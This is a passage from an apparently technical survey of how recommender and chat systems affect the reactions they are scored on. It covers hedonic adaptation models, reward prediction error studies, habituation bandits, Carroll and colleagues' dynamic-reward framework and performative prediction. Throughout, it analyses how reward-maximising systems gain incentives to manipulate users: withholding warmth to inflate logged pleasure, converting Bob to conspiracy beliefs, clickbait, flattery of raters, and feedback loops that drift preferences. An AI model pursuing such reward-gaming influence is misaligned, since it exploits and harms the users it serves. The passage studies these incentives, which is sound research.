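Within that limit, some schedules need much less stimulus than others. Ten steps at x = 10 use 100 units of stimulus and produce a total feeling of 19.98. Climbing from 1 to 10 one unit at a time uses 55 units and produces 18.0. For similar reasons, the best plan in Baucells and Sarin's model starts low and rises when a person can afford to stay above their reference level. In one of their examples, with 100 units to spend over ten periods, the best plan gives a total utility of 16.1, compared with 12 for equal spending in every period.

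The formula also predicts negative feelings when x falls. If the baseline has reached 10 and x drops to 0, the feelings are −10, −5, −2.5 and so on, which add up to −20 and bring the user's net total to zero. A developer who removes a popular closing line may see a similar dip in the weeks afterwards, and could mistake it for proof that the line had been benefiting users all along.

All of this assumes that people adapt completely. Baucells and Sarin let the reference level depend partly on a comparison with other people, which past consumption doesn't affect. If that comparison has a weight of 20% and stays at 0, a constant x = 10 keeps producing a feeling of 2 at every step, and the total grows without limit. The surveys of disability and lottery wealth suggest that some effects on people's lives last in this way, so the bound of 20 applies best to small repeated pleasures.

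### Counting only the good moments

A heart button can register pleasure but not disappointment. Suppose the signal equals f when f is positive and zero otherwise, and the system alternates between x = 10 and x = 0. After a few rounds, the baseline swings between 3.33 and 6.67. The user then feels 10 − 3.33 = +6.67 when x = 10 and 0 − 6.67 = −6.67 when x = 0. These feelings cancel out over a full cycle, but the total recorded signal grows by 6.67.

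| Schedule over 100 steps | Recorded signal | Total feeling |
|---|---|---|
| x = 10 at every step | 20 | 20 |
| x alternates between 10 and 0 | 338 | 6.7 |

Alternation scores about 17 times higher than constant warmth in the log, but only a third as high on what the user felt. Most of the recorded pleasure is relief from a deprivation that the system imposed. A developer who tracked the average reaction per treat would rate longer gaps even higher, because two steps without a treat raise the reaction to the next one to 8.57.

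A myopic system would not learn this schedule, because at any single step x = 10 earns at least as much as x = 0. A system with a two-step horizon could learn it, because once the baseline has reached 10, giving a treat now and at the next step earns nothing, while withholding it now and giving it at the next step earns 5.

The damage is greater if people feel losses more strongly than equal gains. In their numerical examples, Baucells and Sarin take the square root of each gap and multiply losses by 2.25. On that scale, a treat adds 2.58 points and its absence subtracts 5.81, so each cycle leaves the user 3.2 points worse off while the logged values keep improving.

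Withholding can still be sensible. In the same model, a person whose reference level starts too high for their budget may do best to stop consuming for a while, let the level fall, and then increase consumption again. Once a loss is large, making it larger hurts only a little more, so taking the losses together hurts less than spreading them out. However, the person's total includes these bad periods, while a count of hearts omits them.

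### A worn favourite against a fresh rival

The model so far has one baseline for all items. The lunch experiments suggested that much of the fading is specific to the item, so we can instead give each item its own baseline, which moves only when the system shows that item. If item A has a strength of 10 and item B a strength of 6, three showings of A draw reactions of 10, 5 and 2.5. Their average is 5.83, slightly less than the reaction of 6 to the first showing of B.

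A learner that scores items by their average reaction now ranks B above A. One that uses only the latest reaction would do so after two showings of A. Yet when both have been shown the same number of times, the reaction to A is stronger than the reaction to B by 10 to 6. Given a steady supply of new items, such a learner would keep replacing good material with new, weaker material, and each replacement would appear correct in its data.

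With a single shared baseline, reactions to A and B fall by the same amount, so the gap of 4 between them remains as long as the learner compares reactions from the same date. If it pools dates, it can again rank B above A, because the reaction to A is only 4 once the baseline has reached 6, which is less than the reaction to B would have been on the first day. A developer therefore needs to compare items at equal exposure if the fading is specific to each item and on the same date if it is general, and matching both is safest.

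### Happiness as a prediction error

The baseline b can also be read as a person's forecast. Then f is the error in the forecast, and α is how quickly the person learns from that error. Neuroscientists call the gap between received and expected reward a *reward prediction error*, and many think dopamine neurons signal it.

Rutledge, Skandali and colleagues (2014), in *A computational and neural model of momentary subjective well-being*, tested whether such errors predict how happy people say they are. Twenty-six people in a brain scanner made 150 choices between a sure amount of money and a gamble. After every two or three choices, they moved a slider to show how happy they were at that moment. The researchers fitted this equation to each person's ratings:

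Happiness(t) = w₀ + w₁ Σ γ^{t−j} CR_j + w₂ Σ γ^{t−j} EV_j + w₃ Σ γ^{t−j} RPE_j

Each sum runs over the trials j up to the current trial t. CR is a sure reward the person took, EV is the average payoff of a gamble the person took, and RPE is the gamble's outcome minus that average. The weights w measure how much each of these matters. The forgetting factor γ, between 0 and 1, makes older trials count for less.

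On average, the equation explained 47% of the variation in a person's ratings (r² = 0.47), with a forgetting factor of 0.61. A pound won five trials earlier therefore had about 8% of the effect of a pound just won. The players' money grew from £20 to an average of £28.51, but their happiness went from 60 to 54 on a 100-point scale, which was not a statistically significant change.

The weight on EV in this equation is positive, so a promising gamble cheers people up when they choose it. But EV is also subtracted inside the prediction error, which has a larger weight. Daswani and Leike give the fitted weights as 0.35 for EV and 0.8 for the error, so once the result is known, each extra unit of expectation changes happiness by 0.35 − 0.8 = −0.45. By analogy, an assistant that promises a brilliant answer may please the user at first, but an ordinary answer may then lower the user's happiness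 by more than the promise raised it.

The result has replicated fairly well. Rutledge and colleagues found the same pattern of weights among 18,420 people who played a shorter version on their phones. FORRT's *A computational and neural model of momentary subjective well-being*, an entry in an atlas of replications, lists a preregistered replication from 2021 that mostly confirmed the findings.

It is less clear that the equation works because it includes expectations. When Daswani and Leike reanalysed the phone data, a model with recent rewards and no expectations did almost as well as the full equation (median r² of 0.46 against 0.47). The average payoff in the phone game was close to zero, so rewards and surprises were nearly the same. A laboratory experiment by Rutledge and colleagues separates them better, because it hid the outcomes of about half the gambles. Among its 21 participants,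 the version with prediction errors did better than the version with plain gamble rewards (0.43 against 0.39). *Momentary subjective well-being depends on learning and not reward* (Blain and Rutledge, 2020) later varied the size and probability of rewards independently. Happiness followed people's errors about how likely a reward was, which they needed for learning, and the size of the reward did not have the same influence.

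The equation also lacks a baseline that changes slowly. A sure reward on every trial would lift happiness for as long as it continued, because the effect of old rewards fades but the effect of new ones does not shrink as they become expected. *Dissociable roles of reward prediction error in the contrasting mood dynamics* adds a term for gradual drift in mood during a session, and the extended equation explains between 64% and 69% of the variation in three datasets and 47% in a clinical one. A straight-line drift over one session falls far short of modelling a hedonic treadmill, which Rutledge and colleagues mention only as a possible extension of their approach.

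### What happens when the forecast is right

The treadmill follows directly from Daswani and Leike's definition of happiness as value received minus value expected. For an artificial learner at one step, the formula is

happiness = r + γV̂(after) − V̂(before)

Here r is the reward just received, V̂ is the learner's estimate of all the reward still to come, and γ is now a discount on the future. Happiness has two parts: the reward compared with what the learner expected, and any news about later rewards. In the paper's example, a plane passenger gets a free drink and then hears that the engines have failed. The drink is a pleasant surprise, but the bad news outweighs it, so she is unhappy.

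If the learner's estimates are correct, V̂(before) is the average of r + γV̂(after), so happiness depends only on luck and averages zero. A learner could stay happy by always expecting the worst, but then it would have no reason to try anything and would act badly. Daswani and Leike acknowledge that the definition doesn't explain why some people are steadily happier than others.

Gershman (2025), in *Subjective functions*, adds up the same errors over the future. With the estimates held fixed, the intermediate terms cancel much as they did in the baseline model, and the expected sum is

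V − V̂

or the true value of a situation minus its estimated value. Anything whose worth a person already knows offers no further surprise, however good it is. Gershman proposes that people choose goals partly by this quantity, which would explain why someone who has solved a maze doesn't want to walk it again. It also fits experiments in which people preferred rising payments to falling ones, even when the rising series paid less in total.

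Pure surprise-seeking is too extreme, since people still enjoy some things they know well. Gershman therefore also considers a mixture of surprise and plain value. Once learning is complete, the surprise disappears and only part of the value remains, which resembles the partial adaptation in Baucells and Sarin's model.

Small changes in the equations can lead to very different predictions. Curmei and colleagues, who model the users of recommendation systems, represent hedonic adaptation as a steady drift back to a fixed set of tastes, whatever the system shows. The system can't raise the baseline in that model, so it has no need to escalate. In another of their models, users compare each item with a running average of their past ratings, and their tastes move towards items that pleasantly surprise them. At first, a recommender that always picks the top-rated item increases liking. Once expectations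 catch up, a slightly disappointing rating makes the surprise negative, and the user grows bored until another item restarts the cycle. Curmei and colleagues know of no psychological evidence for such cycles, but they offer them as a prediction that companies could check against their own data.

### Why feelings might be relative at all

Rayo and Becker (2005), in *Evolutionary Efficiency and Happiness*, treat happiness as a measuring instrument with two defects. Its readings have an upper and a lower limit, because a brain can produce only so much pleasure or pain. They are also coarse, so a person can't rank two options whose expected happiness is nearly equal.

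An instrument like that works best when its range is concentrated around the outcomes being compared. Suppose a forager can tell apart 100 grades of happiness and must choose between trees that yield 500 and 505 fruits. If the grades cover everything from 0 to 1,000 fruits, each spans 10 fruits and the trees feel the same. If they cover only 450 to 550, the better tree feels five grades better. Rayo and Becker prove that, as the grades become very fine, the best design in their model is a single sharp step from low to high happiness, placed at the output the forager should expect from the best choice.

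The step must move when conditions change. In their simplest example, good and bad conditions persist, so last period's harvest is the best forecast of this period's. The reference point therefore equals last period's harvest, and the forager feels good only when this period's harvest is larger. Average happiness is the same in every period, however large the harvests become.

Their model also applies to the schedule of deprivation and relief. If the reference point just copies recent results, a forager can make itself happier later by picking less fruit now. This doesn't work if the reference point is a forecast that accounts for effort, because the forager knows it could have picked more. Similarly, an assistant's cold replies may lower the baseline of users who take them as the new normal. Users who know the assistant could have been warm, and expect it to be warm next time, would feel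 the loss and get no extra pleasure when the warmth returned.

This explains how relative feelings could have helped our ancestors, but it is a derivation from assumed limits, not a test. In *The pursuit of happiness*, Dubey, Griffiths and Dayan (2022) tried the idea in simulation. Their agents searched a small grid for food and learned from a weighted mix of three quantities: the actual reward, the reward minus what the agent expected from that action, and the reward minus a fixed aspiration level. The researchers looked for the weights that led agents to collect the most food.

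In a simple grid, agents that learned only from the comparison with an aspiration level collected an average reward of 2,097 over a lifetime of 2,500 steps. Agents that learned from the actual reward alone collected 1,322. The aspiration level made every empty square a disappointment, so the agents moved on to squares they hadn't tried. When the food changed place every 1,250 steps, the advantage grew:

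| What the agent learned from | Reward collected in 5,000 steps |
|---|---|
| Actual reward | 840 |
| Reward minus expectation | 1,483 |
| Reward minus aspiration | 2,669 |
| Both comparisons | 2,846 |

Agents that had learned from the actual reward alone gave the old food square a very high value and took a long time to give up on it. Faster learning came with lower happiness, which Dubey and colleagues equate with the mixed reward the agent receives. Agents with too high an aspiration level were very unhappy and found less food, and agents facing many similar options stayed dissatisfied without doing any better.

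The comparison makes relative feelings look somewhat more useful than they are, because the plain agents had no incentive to explore beyond occasional random moves. Engineers have other ways to supply that incentive, such as a standard bonus for novelty, which might make up much of the difference without requiring the agent to be disappointed.

### Learners that plan for fading

If reactions fade with use and recover with rest, a system can learn when to use each option as well as which options are good. The usual framework is the *multi-armed bandit*, in which the learner picks one option at each step and sees the reward for that option only. Most bandit algorithms assume that each option's reward distribution stays fixed, so they eventually settle on the option that seems best and keep choosing it.

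In *Non-Stationary Bandits with Habituation and Recovery Dynamics*, Mintz, Aswani and colleagues (2017) give each option a hidden state that changes according to whether the learner has just used it. The option's average reward depends on that state and on some fixed qualities. Their algorithm estimates both from past rewards, then picks the option with the highest plausible reward given those data. If item A is good but recent use has lowered its reward, the algorithm can therefore return to it later, whereas a learner using a simple average would have dropped it for item B.

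The baseline model shows why rotation pays. Suppose every item has a strength of 10 and its own baseline, which rises by the usual rule when the system shows the item and halves at each step when it shows something else. Once the rotation has settled, each showing produces:

| Items in rotation | Feeling per step |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 6.67 |
| 3 | 8.57 |
| 4 | 9.33 |

Rotating two items keeps the feeling at +6.67. Alternating treats with nothing also produced +6.67 earlier, but the feeling dropped to −6.67 in between, when there was no second item to fill the gap. Rotating four ordinary items keeps the feeling above 9 indefinitely, while a single item would have to keep getting stronger to do the same.

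The algorithm does not escalate because the model has a fixed list of options and hidden states with upper and lower limits, so only the timing can be improved. If engineers kept adding stronger options, the algorithm would use them. Rotating options would also stop helping if each user had one baseline shared across all of them, since four equally warm closing lines would all raise the same expectation of warmth.

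Mintz and colleagues prove that the algorithm's shortfall against the best possible plan grows only with the logarithm of time. The shortfall of ordinary bandit algorithms grows in proportion to time because they keep making the same mistake. In a simulated test of motivational messages, people walked roughly 1,000 more steps a day under the new algorithm than under the alternatives. The settings for the simulated walkers were estimated from a trial of physical activity and weight loss, so the test shows that the method works on people whose habituation matches the model.

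The proof assumes that the learner already knows the rule by which people tire of each option and recover, including how fast, and has to learn only the starting states and the options' fixed qualities. In practice, these speeds vary widely. A system that assumed people recover from everything within a week, as they did from macaroni, would replay a favourite chorus much too soon.

Related models include Kleinberg and Immorlica's recharging bandits (2018) and Leqi and colleagues' rebounding bandits (2021). Hwang, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Block Optimism for Nonstationary Bandits with Latent Linear Dynamics*, note that such models typically tie an option's reward to its own past use, or to the time since its last use. That misses how watching one thriller can make a viewer tired of all thrillers. In their model, every action shifts a single hidden state, which affects the reward for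 every later action.

This makes planning much harder, because each choice could matter forever. Hwang and colleagues assume that the effect of an action shrinks by at least a constant factor at each step, so the distant past hardly matters. Repeating a short block of actions then comes close to the best plan. Their algorithm tries promising blocks and updates its estimates after each one. Its shortfall grows roughly with the square root of the number of steps, while the earlier method for this model guaranteed a shortfall that grew with the two-thirds power. Over a million steps, ignoring constants and logarithms, these rates give 1,000 and 10,000.

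Unlike Mintz and colleagues' learner, this one doesn't need the rate at which people tire in advance, but it still assumes a linear rule that never changes. A user who grows permanently fond or sick of the assistant violates that assumption.

Because actions now affect each other's rewards, the best block may also include a step that yields little reward itself but increases the reward from the next one. This step can be a change of subject or a deliberately cold reply. If the reward counts hearts but not disappointment, the algorithm has no basis for choosing the change of subject over the cold reply.

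## Mathematical theory of a system that changes the reactions it is scored on

The models of adaptation represent a user as a fixed mechanism, in which warmth moves the baseline and the gap between the two produces a feeling. They don't cover a user whose standards change, such as one who disliked flattery in March and asks for it in June. Two bodies of theory deal with such changes. Carroll and colleagues study what a system should maximise when its own actions alter the person who scores it. Research on *performative prediction* examines what happens when developers keep retraining a model on data that earlier versions have influenced.

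### Scores that depend on who is judging

The usual formula for reinforcement learning has one reward function R. Carroll and colleagues replace it with a family of functions R_c, one for each state of mind c that the person could be in. A state of mind includes anything that affects how the person judges the system, such as tastes, beliefs and moods. Their *dynamic reward Markov decision process* has five parts:

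- the situations s that can arise outside the person
- the states of mind c
- the actions a open to the system
- a rule that gives the probability of the next situation and the next state of mind, given the current ones and the action
- a reward R_c(s, a, s′) for each state of mind, where s′ is the next situation

The fourth part allows for influence, because the system's action helps determine the person's next state of mind. The fifth part lets a person in one state of mind score events that happen while they are in another, as when someone sober objects to the drink they will ask for once drunk.

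In this model, a system influences a person whenever their state of mind develops differently than it would if the system always did nothing. Even an assistant that picked its replies at random would influence people if those replies happened to make them irritable.

It is less clear whether a user who has tired of a closing line has changed their state of mind in the relevant sense. Carroll and colleagues think satiation generally shouldn't count, since someone who refuses a second breakfast hasn't changed their values. But training a reward model on hearts doesn't separate satiation from a change of values, so in practice both look like a new reward function.

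Treating the person's state of mind as one more feature of the situation can turn this back into an ordinary reinforcement learning problem. Carroll and colleagues prove that this always works once someone has decided how to score a whole history of events, but making that decision is the hard part.

### Bob and the conspiracy theories

Bob, the main example in Carroll and colleagues, dislikes conspiracy theories. At each step a system can show him some or do nothing. Showing them makes him a believer by the next step, while doing nothing returns him to his original views. The two versions of Bob score the system's actions as follows:

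| | System shows conspiracy theories | System does nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Original Bob | −100 | 10 |
| Believing Bob | 100 | −100 |

Suppose Bob scores each step by how he feels at that moment, which is roughly what happens when a recommender adds up clicks. He gives the first conspiracy theory −100 and each later one +100.

| Horizon | Total if the system always shows them | Total if it never does |
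|---|---|---|
| 1 | −100 | 10 |
| 2 | 0 | 20 |
| 3 | 100 | 30 |
| 10 | 800 | 100 |

From a horizon of three steps, turning Bob into a believer pays.

The answer changes if one version of Bob scores all three steps. The original Bob gives the conspiracy theories −300 and inaction 30, while the Bob who believes them gives the theories 300 and inaction −300, so no policy is best for both.

Carroll and colleagues also prove a more general result. Their Theorem 1 covers finite problems without randomness, in which the person has two possible states of mind and one action can move them permanently from the first to the second. If the system can earn a higher long-run average of moment-by-moment reward after changing the person than it can without ever doing so, then every reward-maximising policy changes the person, provided the horizon is long enough.

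Making the change lowers the system's score once, then raises it at every later step, as with the assistant that asked users whether they were lonely. The theorem does not cover Bob, because he can change back, but the same arithmetic applies to him. The condition would fail if people adapted completely to everything, as in the simplest baseline model, because neither average could stay above zero.

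A defender of moment-by-moment scoring could still argue that Bob should become a believer because he gains more than he loses, but only by assuming that points awarded by different versions of Bob are worth the same and can be added up. Adding them up also gives each version a reason to exaggerate. To protect himself over ten steps, original Bob would have to score the first conspiracy theory below −800. Believing Bob could then raise his own scores in reply, and the two versions would keep exaggerating indefinitely.

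### Why neither a short nor a long horizon is safe

A myopic system leaves Bob alone because it counts only the initial loss. With clickbait, though, the myopic system causes the harm. Suppose an ordinary headline gets 2 clicks from a trusting reader. A misleading one gets 3 but disillusions the reader, and every headline after that gets 1. These numbers are invented, but the structure comes from Carroll and colleagues' clickbait example.

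With a horizon of one step, the misleading headline gets 3 clicks and the ordinary one gets 2. Over ten steps, starting with the misleading headline yields 12 clicks, while ten ordinary headlines yield 20. Avoiding clickbait was one of YouTube's reasons for exploring longer horizons. The best ten-step plan still ends with a misleading headline, for a total of 21 clicks, because nothing after the tenth step counts.

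A horizon of two steps, with a new plan at every step, would happen to avoid both problems. But a real product can influence people in many ways, and each has its own threshold. Lengthening the horizon has three effects:

- It makes more kinds of influence possible. A system can't learn a ten-step method of persuasion if its training counts only five steps.
- It gives delayed gains time to exceed the initial cost, as with Bob.
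- It brings delayed harm into the total, as with clickbait.

The first two are reasons for a short horizon, and the third is a reason for a long one. Some influence raises the system's score at every horizon. Flattery would do this if it pleased people immediately and also made them come back. If the harm never shows up in people's reactions, as with Alice and her diet, no horizon will reveal it.

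### Eight answers to the question of whose feelings count

Because no choice of horizon solves the problem, Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives that differ mostly in which version of the person does the scoring.

| Objective | Whose evaluation counts | What goes wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | The person at each moment | It can pay to make people easier to please |
| Final reward | The person at the end | Earlier objections count for nothing, so manipulating Bob pays even at a horizon of one |
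| Initial reward | The person at the start | It can lock people in, or push them away from their original feelings |
| Natural shifts reward | The person as they would have become without the system | It gives up on improving on that course, and can still cause unwanted influence |
| Constrained real-time reward | The person at each moment, but the system may not alter their natural course | Often only inaction qualifies |
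| Myopic reward | The person now, for the next step only | Clickbait pays, and the system may become much less capable |
| Privileged reward | One version that somebody has chosen as correct | Somebody has to choose, and the system may still push people away from that version |
| ParetoUD | Every version the person could become | Often only inaction qualifies |

Current training methods resemble several of these rows. Recommenders trained on accumulated clicks are closest to real-time reward. Standard chatbot training resembles final reward, because raters judge a reply after reading it, when any flattery or false confidence has already influenced them. It also resembles myopic reward when each reply is scored separately. If developers collect feedback once and then train a system for long conversations against a frozen reward model, the method is close to initial reward.

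### Holding people to their first opinion

A system scored by a person's original feelings can't raise its score by changing those feelings later. This works for Bob if he starts out disliking conspiracy theories. But if he already believes them when the developer trains the reward model, the best policy keeps him a believer and pulls him back if he begins to doubt. Similarly, a therapy chatbot trained on a new patient's preferences might encourage the unhealthy habits of thought that the patient sought therapy to change. Retraining the reward model may not fix this, because a person kept in the same state of mind will express the same preferences again.

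Carroll and colleagues describe a cooking game in which a robot helps a person make soup, and the person grows to like whichever job they do. Each onion they put in a pot moves their taste halfway towards onion work, and each plate they deliver moves it halfway towards plates. If the person starts out caring only about plates, a robot that maximises their score under their original taste would stop them from touching an onion, in case they began to enjoy it. A robot that maximises their enjoyment moment by moment would block the plates instead, because each soup needs three onions but only one plate, so a person who likes onion work has more to enjoy.

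Scoring a system by a person's original feelings can also reward it for changing those feelings. Charlie drinks one unit of water a day and wants to drink two, but he always drinks one less than he aims for. The system can frighten him about dehydration until he aims for three. He then drinks two, which raises his score by his original feelings from −1 to 0. But Charlie now wants three, worries about it, and scores his life at −5. In another example, adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man's greatest ambition is to be a poet. His assistant encourages him until he becomes one. He hates it, but the assistant keeps encouraging him because his earlier self would have approved.

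### Influence that people want

Teachers and therapists change what people want, and people often go to them for that reason. Carroll and colleagues give the example of Diana, whose AI personal trainer can nudge her to exercise when she is tired and scrolling on the sofa. She doesn't want nudges while she is tired, but once energised she wants them, even for the next time she is tired.

Diana's scores are identical to Bob's, but the trainer uses nudges where the recommender uses conspiracy theories. Many people would approve of the trainer and object to the recommender, yet any formula based only on the scores and the causal structure must give the same answer in both cases.

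The model omits what matters, perhaps that Bob was misled and Diana wasn't. To include that difference, somebody has to define being misled and measure it, and a developer who has only hearts can't tell from the scores who was misled.

Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, argue that developers can't avoid influencing people's preferences, so they should aim to govern that influence. Even asking people what they want can change the answer. For example, patients judge a treatment more favourably when they hear its survival rate than when they hear the equivalent death rate. Kanwal and Tran divide preferences into momentary wants, practical goals, commitments tied to identity, and values, which can conflict within one person. On this view, Diana's wish to be left alone is a momentary want that conflicts with a longer commitment. Kanwal and Tran would accept changes in preferences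 that are coherent, rest on sound beliefs, have people's endorsement on reflection, and leave people more capable and protected from manipulation.

These standards fit Bob and Diana better than any total in the table does, but a developer couldn't yet use them as a training objective. Reflective endorsement has the original problem, because Bob also endorses his beliefs once he holds them. Requiring sound beliefs does more to rule out his case, but someone has to judge which beliefs are sound.

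Carroll and colleagues' own proposal, ParetoUD, avoids judging the influence itself. A policy passes only if every version of the person that could come about scores it at least as highly as inaction. Among the policies that pass, the system must use one that it couldn't improve for one version without making it worse for another. Their examples give mixed results:

- Bob. Original Bob scores three steps of conspiracy theories at −300 and inaction at 30, so the system must leave him alone.
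- Diana. The tired Diana's scores are the same as original Bob's, so the trainer may never nudge her.
- Charlie. Whether he aims for two, three or four units, every version of him would rather drink two than one. Frightening him therefore passes, although his actual moment-by-moment score falls from −1 to −5.

The rule is therefore too strict for Diana and arguably too lenient for Charlie. Carroll and colleagues acknowledge that it is strict and describe Charlie's outcome as hard to assess. The rule also needs a definition of inaction, which is awkward for a chat assistant because inaction could mean staying silent, giving a plain reply, or using last year's model. In the clickbait example, they treat ordinary news as the default and call the choice somewhat arbitrary.

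ParetoUD seems more useful as a warning than as a training objective. If some version of a user would rather the assistant had done nothing, a person should review the case before the system acts on it.

### Retraining on reactions the model has changed

Most developers keep retraining the model on recent reactions without planning how it will influence people. Each round optimizes only for current reactions, but it also changes the reactions used in later rounds. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2021) gave this process its standard mathematical form. A prediction is *performative* if making it changes the outcome it was meant to predict, as when a traffic app predicts that a road will be fastest and sends so many drivers down it that it jams.

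Let θ now stand for a model's settings, and D(θ) for the data that people produce after the developer releases it. Two kinds of model could count as the solution:

- A *performatively stable* model has the lowest error on the data that it produces itself. Retraining on D(θ) gives back the same θ.
- A *performatively optimal* model has the lowest error when each candidate faces the data that it would itself produce.

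Perdomo and colleagues illustrate the difference with a biased coin, which translates easily into hearts. Suppose an assistant writes warm replies (x = 1) and plain ones (x = −1), and the true chance of a heart is

0.5 + 0.2x + 0.2θx

The first 0.2 is people's own preference for warmth. The last term is the model's influence, which might arise because the assistant puts more effort into replies it predicts people will like. The model predicts that the chance of a heart is 0.5 + θx. Without the model's influence, 70% of warm replies would get a heart.

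| Model | θ | Predicted hearts for warm replies | Actual hearts | Average squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable | 0.25 | 75% | 75% | 0.188 |
| Optimal | 0.33 | 83% | 77% | 0.183 |

The stable model's forecast is exactly right, but the optimal model has a lower average error even though its forecast is wrong. The optimal model exaggerates people's preference for warmth, which makes their reactions more lopsided and so easier to predict. "Optimal" here means only that the prediction error is lowest. A developer who aimed for the lowest error would create an influence incentive, much like the one in Bob's case, even though the model's only task is to forecast.

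*Dissecting Performative Prediction*, a survey by Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues (2026), explains why developers more often end up with stable models than optimal ones. To check stability, they need only retrain a model on the data that results from deploying it and see whether it changes. To check optimality, they would have to know how people would react to every other possible model.

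Repeated retraining reaches a unique stable model if people respond weakly enough. Perdomo and colleagues combine three quantities:

ρ = εβ/γ

The sensitivity ε measures how far the data can move when the model changes by one unit. The smoothness β limits how strongly a change in the data can affect the fit. The strong convexity γ measures how sharply the error rises as the model moves away from its best setting. If ρ is below 1, each round of retraining multiplies the distance to the stable model by at most ρ. In the example with hearts, the corresponding factor is 0.2, so retraining converges within a few rounds.

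Convergence can fail if any of the conditions fails. Suppose people react to a closing line with a heart only while the line is rare. The model predicts hearts, so the assistant uses the line everywhere, and the hearts stop. The retrained model predicts no hearts, so the assistant drops the line, and people begin to miss it. The predictions then alternate between 1 and 0 forever. No stable model exists in this case because the response jumps instead of changing gradually.

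### How a small error feeds itself

Even when retraining converges, it may end up a long way from where people started. Let θ be the warmth of the assistant's replies and m the warmth that people want, both measured from what people wanted before they used it. People adjust to what they get, so

m = kθ

where k is the strength of their response. Suppose the developer's measurements always come out 0.1 too high, perhaps because the users who tap hearts like warmth slightly more than the others do. Each retraining then sets

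next θ = m + 0.1 = kθ + 0.1

With k = 0.8 and a start at θ = 0, the loop runs like this:

| Retraining | Warmth given, θ | Warmth wanted afterwards, m | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.10 | 0.08 | 0.02 |
| 2 | 0.18 | 0.14 | 0.04 |
| 5 | 0.34 | 0.27 | 0.07 |
| 10 | 0.45 | 0.36 | 0.09 |
| In the limit | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.10 |

At the limit, the next θ equals the present one, so θ = 0.1/(1 − k) = 0.5 and m = 0.4. The model misses people's current wishes by only 0.1, but those wishes have moved by 0.4. The assistant is therefore 0.5 from what people originally wanted, five times as far as measurement error alone would have put it.

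A developer who checked the model against the latest reactions would never see a gap larger than 0.1. If the check used only the users who tap hearts, the error would be zero in the limit. The developer could detect the drift only by comparing the latest reactions with people's earlier ones, or with those of similar people who never used the assistant.

| Strength of response, k | What happens to θ |
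|---|---|
| 0.5 | Settles at 0.2 |
| 0.8 | Settles at 0.5 |
| 0.9 | Settles at 1 |
| 0.99 | Settles at 10 |
| 1 | Grows by 0.1 at every retraining |
| 1.2 | Reaches 2.6 after 10 retrainings and 18.7 after 20 |

For this loop, with a squared error, ρ equals k, so the table illustrates the convergence condition. The table also shows that a loop with k = 0.99 satisfies the condition but still multiplies the error by 100.

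With k = 0.8, if the developer overshoots by 0.1 once and measures correctly from then on, the overshoot shrinks to 0.08, then 0.064, and eventually disappears. Independent random errors partly cancel out, so the accumulated error is typically about 1.7 times the size of a single one. A bias in the same direction every time builds up to a larger error because none of it cancels.

Reaction signals are prone to that kind of bias, since most people never react. Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo (2026), in *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels*, study a related problem, in which a developer sees outcomes only for the people a model has accepted. A bank, for example, learns about repayment only from the people it lent to. They show that retraining on the observed outcomes alone can take the process in the wrong direction and undermine the guarantee of convergence. An assistant would face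 a similar problem if users who disliked its growing warmth left. Their reactions would drop out of the data, and the remaining users would appear to want more warmth.

### When people respond strongly

*Retraining Seeks Stable Signals* (Hardt, 2026) analyses the same loop but interprets the constant as something real that doesn't depend on the model, such as the quality of a video. Each retraining produces this constant plus β times the previous prediction, so β plays the role of k. Retraining amplifies the real signal just as it amplified the error of 0.1. The sequence of θ values would look the same in both cases, so a developer couldn't tell from it alone whether the loop was amplifying a real taste or an error.

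The developer can at least find out how strong the loop is. In the example, θ goes from 0 to 0.10 to 0.18 over two retrainings. The second step is 0.8 times the first, so k is 0.8 and θ is approaching 0.5. However, Hardt shows that this ratio no longer isolates the feedback if people's response varies over time, as it does with habituation and rising baselines.

Hardt also shows that *regularisation*, a penalty on large values that is commonly used to help models generalise, can make a loop converge when it would otherwise diverge. The penalty divides each update by 1 + δ, where δ is its strength, so the loop converges whenever the size of k is below 1 + δ. With k = 1.2 and δ = 0.5, θ settles at 0.33 and m at 0.4. The result keeps the direction of the fixed part and changes only its size, unless the feedback is stronger for some predictions than others, in which case the direction can change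 too. If the fixed part is an error, the penalty reduces the drift but doesn't remove it.

Anagnostides, Chauhan and colleagues (2026), in *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction*, are less optimistic about regularisation. They warn that a penalty strong enough to force convergence may eliminate the stable models worth finding. They prove that when ρ exceeds 1, finding a stable model is in general as hard as finding a Nash equilibrium, a combination of strategies in which no player gains by changing alone. Theorists have long thought that no efficient algorithm exists for finding such an equilibrium. The result holds even for squared errors and straight-line responses.

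The two papers are compatible because they make different assumptions. Hardt's strongest result assumes that each prediction feeds back on itself in the same way, while the hardness result allows reactions to one kind of output to depend on many other kinds. The second assumption is closer to the case of users who find plain replies curt after weeks of warm ones.

Farina and Perdomo (2026), in *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction*, avoid the difficulty by not requiring a single model. They use *no-regret* learning, in which the average error over time becomes no higher than that of the best fixed model in hindsight. If the developer keeps every model the method produces and picks one at random for each use, the mixture is stable no matter how people respond. In the example of the closing line that people like only while it is rare, retraining on all past data instead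 of the latest batch stops the prediction from alternating wildly and brings it close to one half.

Farina and Perdomo's result also allows people's reactions to depend in any way on the whole history of models. The original framework did not allow this. As Kehrenberg and colleagues point out, it assumes that people react to each model as if it were the first they had met. Farina and Perdomo guarantee that no single fixed model would have fitted the resulting reactions much better, on average, than the sequence of models did.

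Finding such a mixture can require many releases. For general convex losses, their guarantee for an ordinary gradient method requires on the order of 10,000 releases to come within 0.01 of stability, ignoring constants. In *Stabilizing Performative Feedback Loops with Minimal Model Deployments*, Farina and Perdomo (2026) reduce the number to roughly d·log(1/ε), where d is the number of adjustable parameters and ε here is the permitted error. With ten parameters and the same error of 0.01, that is about 46 releases, again ignoring constants. They note that a large platform may manage only a few dozen a year. Because the number grows with d, the method suits a model with a few parameters much better than a neural network with billions. They also show that if ρ is at most 1, the developer can average a slightly stricter kind of stable mixture into a single stable model.

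Stability is a weak property in all these papers because it concerns only how well a model fits people's reactions, not whether those reactions are good. Farina and Perdomo cite cases in which the stable solution has the highest possible error when each model is scored on the reactions it produces. In the loop with k = 1.2, if the developer caps θ at 10, retraining drives θ up to the cap and people come to want a warmth of 12. The model is then stable because no permitted model fits their reactions better, even though people want more warmth than the cap allows.

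## Simulations of learners acting on modelled people

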